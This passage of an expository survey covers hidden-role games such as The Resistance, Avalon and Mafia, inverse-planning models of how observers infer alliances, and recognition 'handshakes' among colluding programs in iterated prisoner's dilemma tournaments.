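max<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*y*</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*)

The uninformed side chooses first, and the informed side replies knowing *x*. The uninformed side also decides how many rounds of messages there will be and how long the messages can be.

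It is fair to let the informed side know the plan, because players who want to agree on one before the deal have to do so in front of everyone, including the people who will turn out to be Spies.

The order in which the sides commit to their strategies also affects the value of the game, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. If the Spies had to commit before the Resistance chose its strategy, the Resistance could pick a long random passphrase for all its members to announce at the same moment at the start of the game. The Spies could not have included the passphrase in their strategy, so everyone would know at once who the Spies were. Carminati and colleagues prove that, with private communication, letting the informed side commit first always gives the same value as playing with the sides revealed.

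Other standard solution concepts do not work for these games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but teammates might still do better by changing together. Suppose two teammates win only if both press the left button, but both press the right one. Neither can win by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though they lose. Another concept, designed for teams, lets members share secret random numbers before play. In a hidden-role game, teammates would have to share the secret before the teams were chosen, and they could then use it as a passphrase to recognise each other.

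Even the role cards can supply a secret of this kind. In the three-player election described earlier, the two majority players can win at most two thirds of the time. Suppose instead that one majority card is marked A and the other B, and that each majority player announces their letter. If the minority player also says A, the group elects the player who said B, and vice versa. If the minority player says neither, the group can elect either of the others. The majority then always wins, even though it may never find out which of the two players who gave the same answer was lying.

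### A trusted mediator, and how to do without one

Carminati and colleagues show how to calculate a hidden-role equilibrium when players can send private messages. They first suppose that the game has a mediator, an extra player whom everyone knows to be on the uninformed side. It is enough to consider one simple procedure for using the mediator. Before each move, every member of the uninformed side privately tells the mediator everything they have observed. The mediator then privately recommends an action to every player, including the opponents, since it may not know who they are. Members of the uninformed side follow its recommendations.

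A more elaborate conversation cannot improve on this, because the mediator can simulate it. The mediator runs a copy of each player, passes messages between the copies and recommends to each player whatever its copy decides to do. Economists call this kind of argument a revelation principle.

Opponents can lie to the mediator and ignore its recommendations. But a report that no honest player in their position could have made would expose them, so the calculation only has to consider lies that could pass as honest reports. The problem becomes a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and a single adversary. If the original game has |*H*| possible histories and at most *k* opponents, the new one has at most |*H*|<sup>*k*+1</sup> nodes, and standard methods such as linear programming can solve it.

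Real games seldom have a mediator, so in the last step the players simulate one using secure multi-party computation. This is a family of cryptographic methods that let a group compute something together while each member learns only their own part of the result. Each player holds a share of the mediator's memory. In a group of five, any three shares can reconstruct the memory, but two reveal nothing about it. The players exchange messages that update the shares and give each player a recommendation. Two Spies cannot read the mediator's memory or stop the computation, except with negligible probability.

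The result holds if the number of players is fixed, the players have private channels, and the informed side is a strict minority that acts as one coordinated adversary. The time needed to find the value then grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

If players can communicate only in public, the problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient way to solve it would also give efficient solutions to a vast class of problems that have no known ones. Carminati and colleagues prove this with a game in which any useful message between teammates would reveal too much to their opponent. The teammates therefore have to coordinate without communicating, and finding the best way to do so is as hard as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

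Uncoordinated opponents are weaker than coordinated ones, but they make the calculation harder because it has to find the best joint plan for several people who each know different things. With private channels, the problem is coNP-hard, so it also has no known efficient algorithm. With only public communication or none, it is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂<sup>P</sup>, a class that contains both NP and coNP.

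### Acting on a guess

Carminati and colleagues illustrate their theory with a version of matching pennies. One of *n* players is secretly the opponent, and all choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The uninformed side wins only if every player, including the opponent, makes the same choice.

If everyone knew who the opponent was, the others could privately agree on a random number and win half the time. With hidden roles and no private messages, they win with probability 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>, or 1/16 with five players. Public discussion does not help, because the opponent hears it too and can choose whichever number the others are less likely to agree on.

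Private channels raise the five-player value to 1/6. The mediator chooses at random from 12 sets of recommendations: two in which all five numbers match and ten in which exactly one player has a different number. If it recommends 0 to the opponent, six equally likely sets remain possible. In four of them, exactly one of the other players has a 1, so the uninformed side has already lost. In the fifth, the others all have 0, and in the sixth, they all have 1. The opponent can't tell these two apart and can win in only one of them, so the uninformed side wins one time in six.

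The mediator never identifies the opponent. When it gives one player a different number, it is in effect guessing that this player is the opponent, and the guess helps if they disobey. The guess is usually wrong, but the mediator still does much better than the players could without it.

The price of hidden roles measures how much the uninformed side loses by not knowing who is on which side. It is the value of the game with the sides revealed, divided by its value with the sides hidden. In games that the uninformed side would always win with the sides revealed, the price is at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely assignment of players to sides. This is because the uninformed side can win with probability at least *p* by playing as if that assignment were correct. No smaller bound holds for all such games, because in some of them the uninformed side wins only by naming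 the exact assignment. With two Spies among five players, there are ten equally likely assignments, so hiding the roles in such a game reduces the uninformed side's chance of winning to one tenth at worst.

### Exact values for Avalon

The Resistance does better than this worst case. Carminati and colleagues calculated exact values for The Resistance and several versions of Avalon, after simplifying the game from roughly 10<sup>56</sup> nodes to 10<sup>8</sup> or fewer. They could treat the Spies as one adversary because, in these versions, the Spies know each other and gain nothing from coordinating further.

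Some versions have extra roles. Mordred is a Spy whom Merlin cannot see. Percival is a Resistance member who sees Merlin and a Spy called Morgana, but doesn't know which is which. The table gives probabilities when both sides play their best.

| Special roles | Five players: three missions succeed | Five players: Spies then identify Merlin | Five players: Resistance wins | Six players: Resistance wins |
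|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (The Resistance) | 0.300 | – | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 0.669 | 0.387 | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.905 | 0.383 | 0.558 | Too large to solve |

The computed values in the first two rows match those that Christiano (2018) had already worked out by hand in *Solving avalon with whispering*.

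The five-player value of The Resistance is 0.3 because the Resistance has three chances to find the one trio without a Spy among ten possible trios. The Spies can let both two-person missions succeed, since the Resistance still needs a successful three-person mission to win. If the Spies never play more than one Fail card between them on a mission, the Resistance learns from a failure only that the trio included a Spy. It therefore wins three times in ten and otherwise loses without having worked out who the Spies are.

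Having Merlin more than doubles the Resistance's chances of winning. With a simulated mediator, the Resistance can use Merlin's knowledge without revealing who supplied it. The Resistance then always completes three missions, and the Spies can do no better than guess at random which of the three Resistance members is Merlin.

With two Mordreds, Merlin can't see either Spy, so he knows no more than an ordinary Resistance member. If Merlin's presence made no other difference, the Resistance would complete its missions with probability 0.3 and then survive a random guess at Merlin's identity with probability 2/3, so it would win with probability 0.2. The actual probability is 5/18, about 0.278, because the mediator can use the role itself to narrow down the possibilities.

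The Spies do best not to claim to be Merlin, so the mediator receives only one claim, from player A. It labels the other players B, C, D and E at random and proposes the teams ABC, ABD and ABE in turn. Six trios include A, so one of these three teams is the whole Resistance half the time. If the first team succeeds, Merlin could be any of its three members, and the Spies guess correctly with probability 1/3. If the second or third succeeds, the Spies know that Merlin is A or B, the only two players on every team so far, and guess correctly with probability 1/2. The Resistance therefore wins with probability 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18.

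The mediator puts B on every team although it has no more reason to trust B than C, D or E. B is there to make Merlin harder to find. An observer who inferred the mediator's trust in each player from its choice of teams would badly overestimate its trust in B.

### What the values say about real play

A hidden-role value is a worst-case guarantee for a side that can agree on its strategy in advance. It doesn't predict how often people or trained agents will win, and they could do better or worse than this value.

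They could be worse because the best strategies are hard to carry out. The Avalon values assume private channels, and without a real mediator the players would need to run cryptographic protocols, which people sitting round a table can't reasonably do. Carminati and colleagues leave open whether anyone can calculate the value of a game with only public communication in finite time. The best strategies can also be very complicated. With Merlin and one Mordred, the five-player value is exactly 731/1782, and Carminati and colleagues suspect that most such strategies would make no sense to a human.

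Results could be better than the guarantee because real opponents make mistakes. The guarantee assumes that Spies know the Resistance's strategy and imitate honest players perfectly. If a Spy hesitates or votes carelessly, an observer with a good model of how Spies behave can learn something that the worst-case analysis leaves out.

Huang and Xiao saw both kinds of departure when groups of 8 to 100 language-model agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, played Mafia. In games with 46 players, five of them mafia, random elimination would give the citizens a 44% chance of winning. The citizens won 70% of the games when all the players made their statements simultaneously before voting, but only 29% when they voted without speaking. Silent players can't organise a random draw, and the mafia can still coordinate its votes and choose whom to kill.

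The talking groups did well partly because the mafia failed to imitate the citizens. In the first games with simultaneous statements, 91% of citizens' opening statements included a claim to be a citizen, compared with 30% of the mafia's. The first day's vote selected a mafia member three times as often as chance. When players instead spoke in turn, mafia members copied what they heard. The share who claimed to be citizens rose from 2% among those who had heard no such claim to 39% among those who had heard three, and the first day's votes were no longer better than chance.

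Even with simultaneous statements, the clue was useful only briefly. The agents kept notes between games, and by their second or third game only 21% of citizens' opening statements included the claim, so its absence was weak evidence of a player's side. An observer who assumed perfect imitation would have missed a useful clue in the first game. Learning to rely on that clue, however, would soon have led an observer to suspect mostly citizens.

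## Comparison with people: guessing alliances from a few moves

The calculations so far took the likelihoods as given, such as an 80% chance that a Spy sabotages a mission. People who have never met don't have such figures, yet they often form a view of who is working with whom after a few moves. Cognitive scientists explain this ability as inverse planning. An observer assumes that others act roughly rationally and works out what they would do for each goal they might have. The observer then infers their goals from what they did, using these predictions as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

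In an example from *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), Alice walks past a Korean and a Lebanese food truck to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers it, since otherwise she would have had no reason to walk further.

### Helping, hindering, cooperating and competing

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied inverse planning to goals that concern another agent. Twenty adults watched short videos of a large and a small shape moving around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small shape's goal was always to reach one of these. The large shape's goal was either to reach one of them itself or to help or hinder the small shape. In the model, a social agent's reward is the other agent's expected reward multiplied by a number ρ, minus a penalty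 for its own moves. The number is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer.

This definition covers helpful acts that look nothing alike, such as pushing the small shape towards the flower, moving a boulder out of the shape's way or stepping aside. To test whether people were relying on appearances instead, Ullman and colleagues built a rival model from ten visual cues, including the distance between the shapes and how it was changing, and fitted it to the participants' answers. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement across 96 clips, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

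| Goal of the large shape | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Cues were enough to tell where a shape was heading, but often not whether it was helping or hindering. The cue model also transferred badly to new kinds of scenes. When it was fitted on scenes without a movable boulder, it correlated with people's judgments at only 0.42 on scenes with one.

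People's judgments did not always match the planning model either. In one scene, the large shape pushed the small one a single step towards the flower and then went to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping, but it was not strong evidence under the model, because the small shape was already almost at the flower and a rational helper did not need to push it.

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, studied people playing with each other. Two players moved around a grid, and each lost one point for every attempted move and gained ten for reaching a square of their own colour. The round ended as soon as either player reached their square, so both could score only by arriving on the same turn. Their model plans in two modes. In the cooperative mode, a player imagines a single agent that controls both players and maximises a weighted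 sum of their points, then carries out their own part of that plan. In the competitive mode, each player maximises their own points given a prediction of what the opponent will do. The model also infers a partner's intention from how likely the partner's moves are under each mode.

How much we can infer about players' intentions from a result depends on the game. When the players' interests coincide, both may reach their goals by luck, so a joint success is weak evidence of what they intended. In a social dilemma, each player could do better by exploiting the other, so a joint success is consistent only with an intention to cooperate.

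About 50 pairs played each of four games for 30 rounds. The model's predictions of how often each pair would cooperate correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. When the model had only one planning mode, the correlation reached 0.91 in one coordination game but fell to about zero in one of the dilemmas. The full model saw each pair's earlier rounds before predicting the next, so some of its success may come from pairs repeating their earlier choices. *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2019) reports that people could tell whether a partner meant to cooperate or compete after a single ambiguous movement.

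### Building teams from three operations

With three players, the observer also has to work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum and colleagues needed a way to calculate what each player would do under any pattern of alliances. They start from a base policy, π<sup>0</sup>, which takes no account of the other players. A player with a base policy might move at random or head for the nearest prize. Three operations then build everything else:

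- Best response (BR) takes a game with one player and finds the policy that earns that player the most.
- Joint planning (JP) takes a game with several players and treats them as one "team-agent" that controls them all and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each player then carries out their own part of the plan.
- REPLACE takes a game and fixed policies for some of its players. It returns a smaller game in which those players' moves are part of the environment, like the weather.

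BR and JP turn games into policies, and REPLACE uses policies to make smaller games, so the output of one operation can feed the next. Shum and colleagues call the results Composable Team Hierarchies. Suppose A thinks that B and C are working together and that they expect A to play naively. To find A's policy in the full game *G*, first replace A with a base policy, which leaves a game for B and C. Joint planning in that game gives the pair's plan. Then put this plan into the original game, which leaves a game for A alone, and find A's best response:

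BR(REPLACE(*G*, JP(REPLACE(*G*, π<sup>0</sup><sub>A</sub>))))

The same operations can describe a traitor. If A, B and C make a joint plan, and C then works out the best response to A and B following it, C's new policy exploits the group's trust, much as a Spy would. A can anticipate the betrayal by working out a best response to C's new policy.

Earlier theories of strategic reasoning cover only part of this range. Level-K models are chains of BR and REPLACE without joint planning, so they cannot represent a player who makes a sacrifice for a team.

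### From moves to alliances

Let *H* be a hierarchy for one player, *s<sub>t</sub>* the state at step *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* the player's move. After *T* moves the observer's belief is

P(*H* | moves) ∝ P(*H*) × P(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>, *H*) × … × P(*a<sub>T</sub>* | *s<sub>T</sub>*, *H*)

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each likelihood comes from the planning calculation:

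P(*a* | *s*, *H*) ∝ exp(β × *Q<sub>H</sub>*(*s*, *a*))

*Q<sub>H</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward that move *a* would bring if *H* were true and the player planned well from then on. β sets how reliably players choose their best move. If one of two moves is worth one point more, players choose it 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

The model finds the probability that two players are cooperating by adding up the probabilities of the hierarchies in which they cooperate, a method called Bayesian model averaging. A simpler alternative is to use only the hierarchy that best fits the moves.

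### The stag-hunt experiments

Shum and colleagues tested the model on nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. A hare stays still and is worth one point to whoever catches it. A stag runs from nearby hunters, and at least two hunters must enter its square together to catch it, sharing 20 points. The game ends when any animal is caught. In some scenes all three hunters worked together, in others only two did, and in the rest each hunted alone.

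The 37 participants, all in the United States, watched each scene a few moves at a time. At three moments in each scene, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. Nine scenes, three moments and three pairs gave 81 average judgements to compare with the model. In a second experiment, people predicted each hunter's next move, which gave 216 points of comparison.

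| Model | Correlation with team judgements | Typical error | Correlation with predicted moves | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over hierarchies | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Single best hierarchy | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Level-K | – | – | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The typical errors are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging helped most with the team judgements, where people could express doubt. It made almost no difference to the predicted moves, probably because each participant had to name one move. The low score for level-K suggests that people expect hunters to plan together, not just to react to one another.

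Despite the correlation of 0.90, the model and people differed in consistent ways. The model's judgements were closer to 0 and 1, while people changed their minds more slowly and with less confidence. In one scene, however, people decided sooner than the model that B and C were a team. The model had started with equal probabilities for all the hierarchies, and giving more weight to cooperative ones brought its answers closer to people's.

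Shum and colleagues set β to 1 for the slider ratings and 5 for the predicted moves, although the hunters were the same. In this comparison, β therefore reflects both how people gave their answers and how reliable they thought the hunters were.

### The move that gives a hunter away

In one scene, B and C at first seem to be closing in on a stag, but at the last moment C turns towards a hare. Both the participants and the model then quickly stopped inferring that B and C were a team.

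A simplified calculation shows why this move matters so much. Its figures are original and do not come from the experiment. Suppose C is two moves from the stag's square and two moves from a hare, in opposite directions, and that each move of delay reduces the value of a prize by 10%. If B and C are a team, going straight for the stag is worth 20 × 0.9, or 18 points to the pair. A step towards the hare and back would delay the catch by two moves and reduce this to 14.6. If C is hunting alone, the stag is worthless, and the hare is worth 0.9 directly or 0.73 after a detour. With β = 1, the likelihoods are:

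| C's move | C and B are a team | C is hunting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the stag | 0.968 | 0.457 |
| Towards the hare | 0.032 | 0.543 |

A step towards the stag is only about twice as likely from a teammate of B's as from a lone hunter, while a step towards the hare is 17 times as likely from a lone hunter as from a teammate. If the chance of a team starts at even and the same likelihoods apply to every move, two steps towards the stag raise the probability of a team to 0.82, and one step towards the hare then cuts it to 0.21.

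The difference comes from how much each hunter stands to gain or lose. A lone hunter gains so little from a hare that, with β = 1, it moves almost at random and often approaches a stag by chance. A hunter in a team would give up several points by leaving. With β = 5, the one step towards the hare would reduce the probability of a team to less than one in a million, but people were far less certain than that.

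The starting belief matters most when there is little evidence. After one step towards the stag, an observer who began at 0.5 reaches 0.68, while one who began at 0.7 reaches 0.83. A mild expectation of cooperation could therefore have made people quicker than the model to see a team.

### What agreement with people leaves open

The hunters had no reason to hide their alliances. A lone hunter could mislead the others by walking towards the stag first, and agents that conceal their side need separate experiments. The model can represent a traitor, but the comparison with people used only hierarchies one level deep, so it did not test whether people reason about someone who anticipates a betrayal.

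Participants also had an easier task than a player in The Resistance. They saw every move and knew what each prize was worth. They did not have to act on their judgements, so a false positive had no consequences for them. In *Too Many Cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues use inverse planning in agents that take part themselves. Each agent infers which sub-tasks the others are working on so that they can divide the work. Those agents are all collaborating, so they do not need to work out whose side anyone is on.

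The scenes were also small. Three players can divide into teams in five ways, five players in 52, and ten in 115,975. The rules of a hidden-role game eliminate most of these, leaving only ten possible pairs of Spies in five-player Resistance. Inference still requires calculating a plan for each remaining possibility, and Shum and colleagues note that their computations scale poorly with the number of agents.

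Outside a grid, an observer must also work out what else a person could have done. Chen and colleagues used language models to suggest these alternatives and rate their costs, then ran inverse planning on the results. Their model counts the social cost of an action as well as the physical effort, so it infers that two people sharing a burrito bite by bite are probably close. The same behaviour would be weaker evidence if the food truck had only one burrito left, because sharing might have been the only way for both to eat. Similarly, approving a mission team is weak evidence of loyalty when a fifth rejection would lose the game. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured how people inferred desires, physical surroundings and relationships from stories like the burrito one.

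The stag-hunt results may also have a simpler explanation. Hunters who cooperate must converge on the same square, so people might have judged alliances from who was approaching whom. The varied layouts make this less likely, but Shum and colleagues did not report a comparison with a cue-based model like Ullman's. They proposed future scenes with doors and buttons, where teammates could help each other from a distance.

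Finally, the experiment measured agreement with people, not accuracy. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy by asking people and 26 AI models whether two people in a 20-second conversation were friends or strangers. Across 96 pairs, the best model and the combined human judgements were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. But people divided their answers evenly, while the strongest models leaned towards "stranger", so equally accurate observers can make different mistakes. In a hidden-role game, an observer who leaned towards distrust would more often mistake teammates for opponents.

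### When altruism can be recovered from behaviour

The stag-hunt observers knew what the hunters were hunting for. If an agent's preferences are also unknown, the same act can look like kindness or self-interest. For example, a cook who leaves the stove free may want to help a colleague, or may just prefer to stand by the window.

Villin and Dimitrakakis studied when an observer can tell these apart. In their model, λ is the weight an agent gives to the others' private rewards. Suppose leaving the stove gains the cook's colleague 4 points, and the cook's choices show that leaving is worth 3 points more to him than staying. If *d* is his private gain from leaving, then *d* + 4λ = 3. The same choices could come from a cook who is indifferent to his colleague (*d* = 3, λ = 0), fairly altruistic (*d* = 1, λ = 0.5) or so altruistic that he leaves against his own taste (*d* = −1, λ = 1).

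If he is then paired with someone who loses 2 points when he leaves the stove, leaving is worth 3, 0 and −3 points to him under the three explanations, so his behaviour shows which explanation is right. Pairing him with another colleague who gained 4 points would not have helped to tell them apart.

The example assumes that the observer knows what the colleagues want, but the theorem holds without this assumption. It assumes that there is one more agent than a group can hold and that the observer sees each agent in two different groups. If switching groups changes the consequences of the agents' actions enough, their behaviour determines every λ exactly and every private reward up to a constant, so not knowing the λs in advance adds no ambiguity.

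The proof applies to agents that have settled into an equilibrium where they choose better actions more often, but not always, with a known β. The agents must also know one another's private rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that the agents would otherwise change their behaviour as they learned about each other, as the uninformed players do in a hidden-role game.

One method tested in simulations first estimates how the agents behave, then finds rewards under which that behaviour is nearly optimal. It does not require a known β or an exact equilibrium. In randomly generated three-player games, where random guessing would score an error of 1, its error in estimating λ was 0.024 when it saw four agents in different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from a single group. A second method, which assumed equilibrium behaviour, had an error of 0.059 with one group. The simulated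 agents did behave that way, so the correct assumption made up for much of the lack of variety in groups.

Villin and Dimitrakakis used a cooking simulation, in which three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs, to compare methods for inferring the chefs' private rewards and using them to build a new partner with any chosen level of altruism. With data from all three pairs, their own method produced a partner that behaved almost as well as one that knew the true rewards. An existing method that learned from one pair confused the chefs' private rewards with their hostility. When the researchers raised the intended altruism of the partner it produced, the human-designed agent standing in for a colleague did no better, and sometimes did worse.

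## Tournaments: programs that recognise partners by their moves

People watching the stag hunts had to infer alliances from moves that the hunters made for other reasons. Programs with the same author can instead identify one another by a sequence of opening moves that the author built into them. Researchers have mostly studied such sequences in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting.

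The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this kind in the 1980s, in which every program played a long match against every other. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both, partly because of which other programs were entered. According to the blog post *A new preprint* (2025), tit-for-tat did not win a much larger recent tournament, which drew on a library of more than 250 strategies.

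### The 2004 tournament

Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, ran a tournament in 2004 for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's, and entrants could submit several programs each. A group from the University of Southampton entered whole teams. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe the basic design. A team has one leader and a number of ordinary members, with one recognition sequence for the leader and another for the members. Every program first plays its own sequence, whatever its opponent does, and then responds to what the opponent played:

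- An ordinary member that recognises the leader cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects, so the leader gets 5 points a round and the member gets 0.
- Two ordinary members cooperate with each other.
- An ordinary member that meets a stranger defects for the rest of the match, which keeps a rival's score down.
- A leader that meets a stranger cooperates twice and then plays tit-for-tat.

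The tournament had 223 entries. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reported that 60 of them came from Southampton, but Rogers and colleagues give four teams of 28, or 112 programs, just over half the field. Slany and Kienreich, who entered rival teams, also count 112 in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the league without noise, Southampton's programs took the first three places with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The best program from outside Southampton, GRIM, scored 100,611. GRIM cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects from then on. A Southampton leader also won the league with noise, in which some moves went wrong at random.

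People disagreed about what this showed. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its solution beat tit-for-tat, but the winning leader played tit-for-tat against strangers and gained its advantage from teammates who let it exploit them. Kendall told Grossman that the rules allowed this, but that multiple entries made it difficult to tell whether the method would beat tit-for-tat in Axelrod's original format. Bertram (2004) discussed the result in the blog post *Iterated PD*, and the economist John Quiggin replied that whether the colluding programs had "won" depended on how one measured success. A leader and a member score 5 points a round between them, while two cooperating players score 6, so the method lowers the team's total to raise its best individual score.

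Slany and Kienreich argued that the size of the team mattered most. They had submitted more than 11,000 copies of a program that would sacrifice itself for their own leader, but the organisers admitted only one. In a 200-round match, each copy would have given the leader about 1,000 points and a program outside the team about 200. By their calculation, another 100 copies would have lifted the leader of one of their teams from sixth place to first, 43% ahead of Southampton's best program. Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told Grossman that the team had entered far too many programs and would have won with around 20. The next year, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. Southampton again won the noisy league, by 5%, but Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise.

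### What a recognition sequence costs

Suppose a match lasts *n* rounds and each recognition sequence takes *k* moves. If the sequences are random, the leader scores an average of 2.25 points per move while the two programs identify each other, and then 5 points in each remaining round. Its total is

2.25*k* + 5(*n* − *k*) = 5*n* − 2.75*k*

Cooperating throughout would have earned the leader 3*n* points, so it gains 2*n* − 2.75*k*. With 200 rounds and a sequence of seven moves, the gain is about 381 points. The leader would still gain slightly if the sequence took 145 moves.

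Shorter sequences produce more false positives. A stranger that moves at random plays one of the team's two sequences with probability 2/2<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 25% for three moves, 1.6% for seven and 0.2% for ten. Each extra move loses the leader 2.75 points per teammate, and it prevents very few mistakes when the sequence is already long. In simulations without noise, Rogers and colleagues found that the leader did best with about seven moves, whatever the size of the team or the field.

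Strangers do not move at random, and many good programs start by cooperating, so a recognition sequence with no defection would match all of them. But a defection can lose the leader many points. After one, GRIM defects for the rest of the match, so a leader that could have earned 3 points a round from GRIM gets about 1. Over a whole match, the leader loses about as much as it gains from one recognised teammate.

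Noise makes recognition harder because both programs must play their sequences correctly. If each move goes wrong with probability 0.1, two programs both complete their seven-move sequences without error only 23% of the time. The Southampton group therefore used error-correcting codes, which add redundant moves so that a program can reconstruct its opponent's sequence even if a few moves go wrong. The table uses the group's formulas for this level of noise.

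| Opening | Moves | Teammates fail to recognise each other | Program accepts a random stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 3 | 47% | 25% |
| Plain sequence | 7 | 77% | 2% |
| Hamming code, corrects one error (used in 2004) | 7 | 28% | 13% |
| BCH code, corrects three errors (used in 2005) | 15 | 11% | 6% |

Noise harmed the team's rivals even more. When two tit-for-tat programs meet, one accidental defection sets off a series of retaliations, whereas teammates that have recognised each other keep cooperating. Rogers and colleagues simulated a noisy tournament with 18 rivals and a team of five using the BCH code. One of the five won 96% of the time, and the leader scored 22% more than an ordinary tit-for-tat program. Quiggin's objection has less force here, since the team's average score of 2.35 points a round was also higher than the best rival's 2.22.

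### Impostors and false alarms

An outsider that learned a team's sequence could exploit its members. Southampton's programs checked that a supposed ordinary member kept cooperating after the opening, with some allowance for noise. This check could not expose a false leader, because a real leader was also supposed to defect. To guard against false leaders, the Southampton group relied on each pair of programs meeting only once, which gave outsiders little chance to learn the leader's sequence. Slany and Kienreich's programs repeated their recognition signals during the match. Each time, the leader randomly chose an interval of 8, 15, 19 or 26 moves and used two of its moves to tell its partner when to expect the next signal.

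Teams are also hard to detect from outside. Slany and Kienreich entered one under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the organisers apparently did not notice. Slany and Kienreich also wrongly suspected a team in a 2005 league that allowed only one program per entrant. Two low-scoring programs cooperated while the winner kept defecting, as if they were sacrificing themselves for it. But the same two programs also gave in to Slany and Kienreich's own entry, with which they had no agreement, because its normal attempts to restore cooperation had accidentally triggered the response.

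Slany and Kienreich also proved that no general procedure can determine from the code of any two programs whether they will produce a simple pattern of this kind. The proof covers programs that may never finish running, so an organiser can still look for the pattern in a 200-round match. It is harder to tell a secret agreement from coincidence, because both can produce the same moves.

### Recognition that nobody designed

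Evolution can also produce recognition signals. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considered mutants entering a population stuck in an inefficient pattern, such as universal defection. The mutants can send a signal without lowering their payoffs. They cooperate with anyone who sends it and defect against everyone else. They do as well as the others against defectors and better among themselves, so they spread. Robson called this signal a "secret handshake".

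Signalling through moves loses points, but the loss can be small. Suppose a mutant opens with two cooperations and a defection (CCD), then cooperates only with opponents that did the same. In a 200-round match, it scores 598 against its own kind and 198 against a program that always defects. The defector scores 208 against the mutant and 200 against another defector. The mutant therefore scores higher on average than the defector if more than about one opponent in 200 is of the mutant's kind.

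But others can copy the signal. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) added a second wave of mutants, who imitate the handshake and then defect. These mutants can invade the cooperators, after which the signal no longer identifies a cooperator. Wiseman and Yilankaya show that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as mutations become extremely rare.

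In a long match, players can punish an impostor. An impostor that plays CCD and defects from the fourth move on scores 208 if its opponent defects for the rest of the match, compared with 598 for a real partner. If the opponent never checks again and keeps cooperating, the impostor scores 992.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, tested whether handshakes would arise without anyone programming them. They used the Moran process, a simple model of evolution in a population of fixed size. At each step, all the players play one another, one is selected to reproduce with probability proportional to its score, and its copy replaces a player chosen at random. The steps repeat until every player has the same strategy.

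The researchers trained three small programs, TF1, TF2 and TF3, to take over populations in which they started as half the players. Their opponents came from a set of 150 strategies. After fewer than 50 generations of mutation and selection, TF1 had developed the opening CCD (cooperate, cooperate, defect) and TF2 the opening CDD. After these moves, each cooperated with its own copies and defected against almost every other strategy. TF3, which trained with 1% noise, developed no such handshake.

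Knight and colleagues then compared all 13,366 pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14. In populations of 14, they measured how often 13 copies of a strategy eliminated a single newcomer, and how often the newcomer replaced all 13. If the strategies made no difference, these outcomes would occur 92.9% and 7.1% of the time.

| Strategy | Eliminates a newcomer | Rank among 164 as a newcomer |
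|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy (handshake designed by people) | 99.8% | 23 |
| TF1 (evolved handshake) | 99.7% | 46 |
| TF2 (evolved handshake) | 99.5% | 30 |
| TF3 (no handshake) | 95.9% | 16 |

A handshake is most useful to a strategy that is already common. A lone newcomer has nobody to recognise, and the early defection in its handshake provokes opponents that would otherwise have cooperated. The most successful newcomer took over the population 21% of the time. It was one of a group of strategies trained to maximise their own scores, which generally did not defect first.

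Nobody programmed the handshakes, but the training conditions favoured them because each program started among many copies of itself and gained a lot by recognising them. Noise may explain why TF3 had no handshake, but TF3 also trained in a smaller population and had fewer internal states. Knight and colleagues left the effect of noise on handshakes for later work.

### Inferring a partner's disposition

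Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a player that needs no special opening. Their Bayesian Reciprocator infers from ordinary moves how much others value one another's payoffs, using the same logic as inverse planning. It considers selfish players, who value only their own payoff, altruists, who value everyone's equally, and players like itself. A Bayesian Reciprocator *i* chooses the action that maximises

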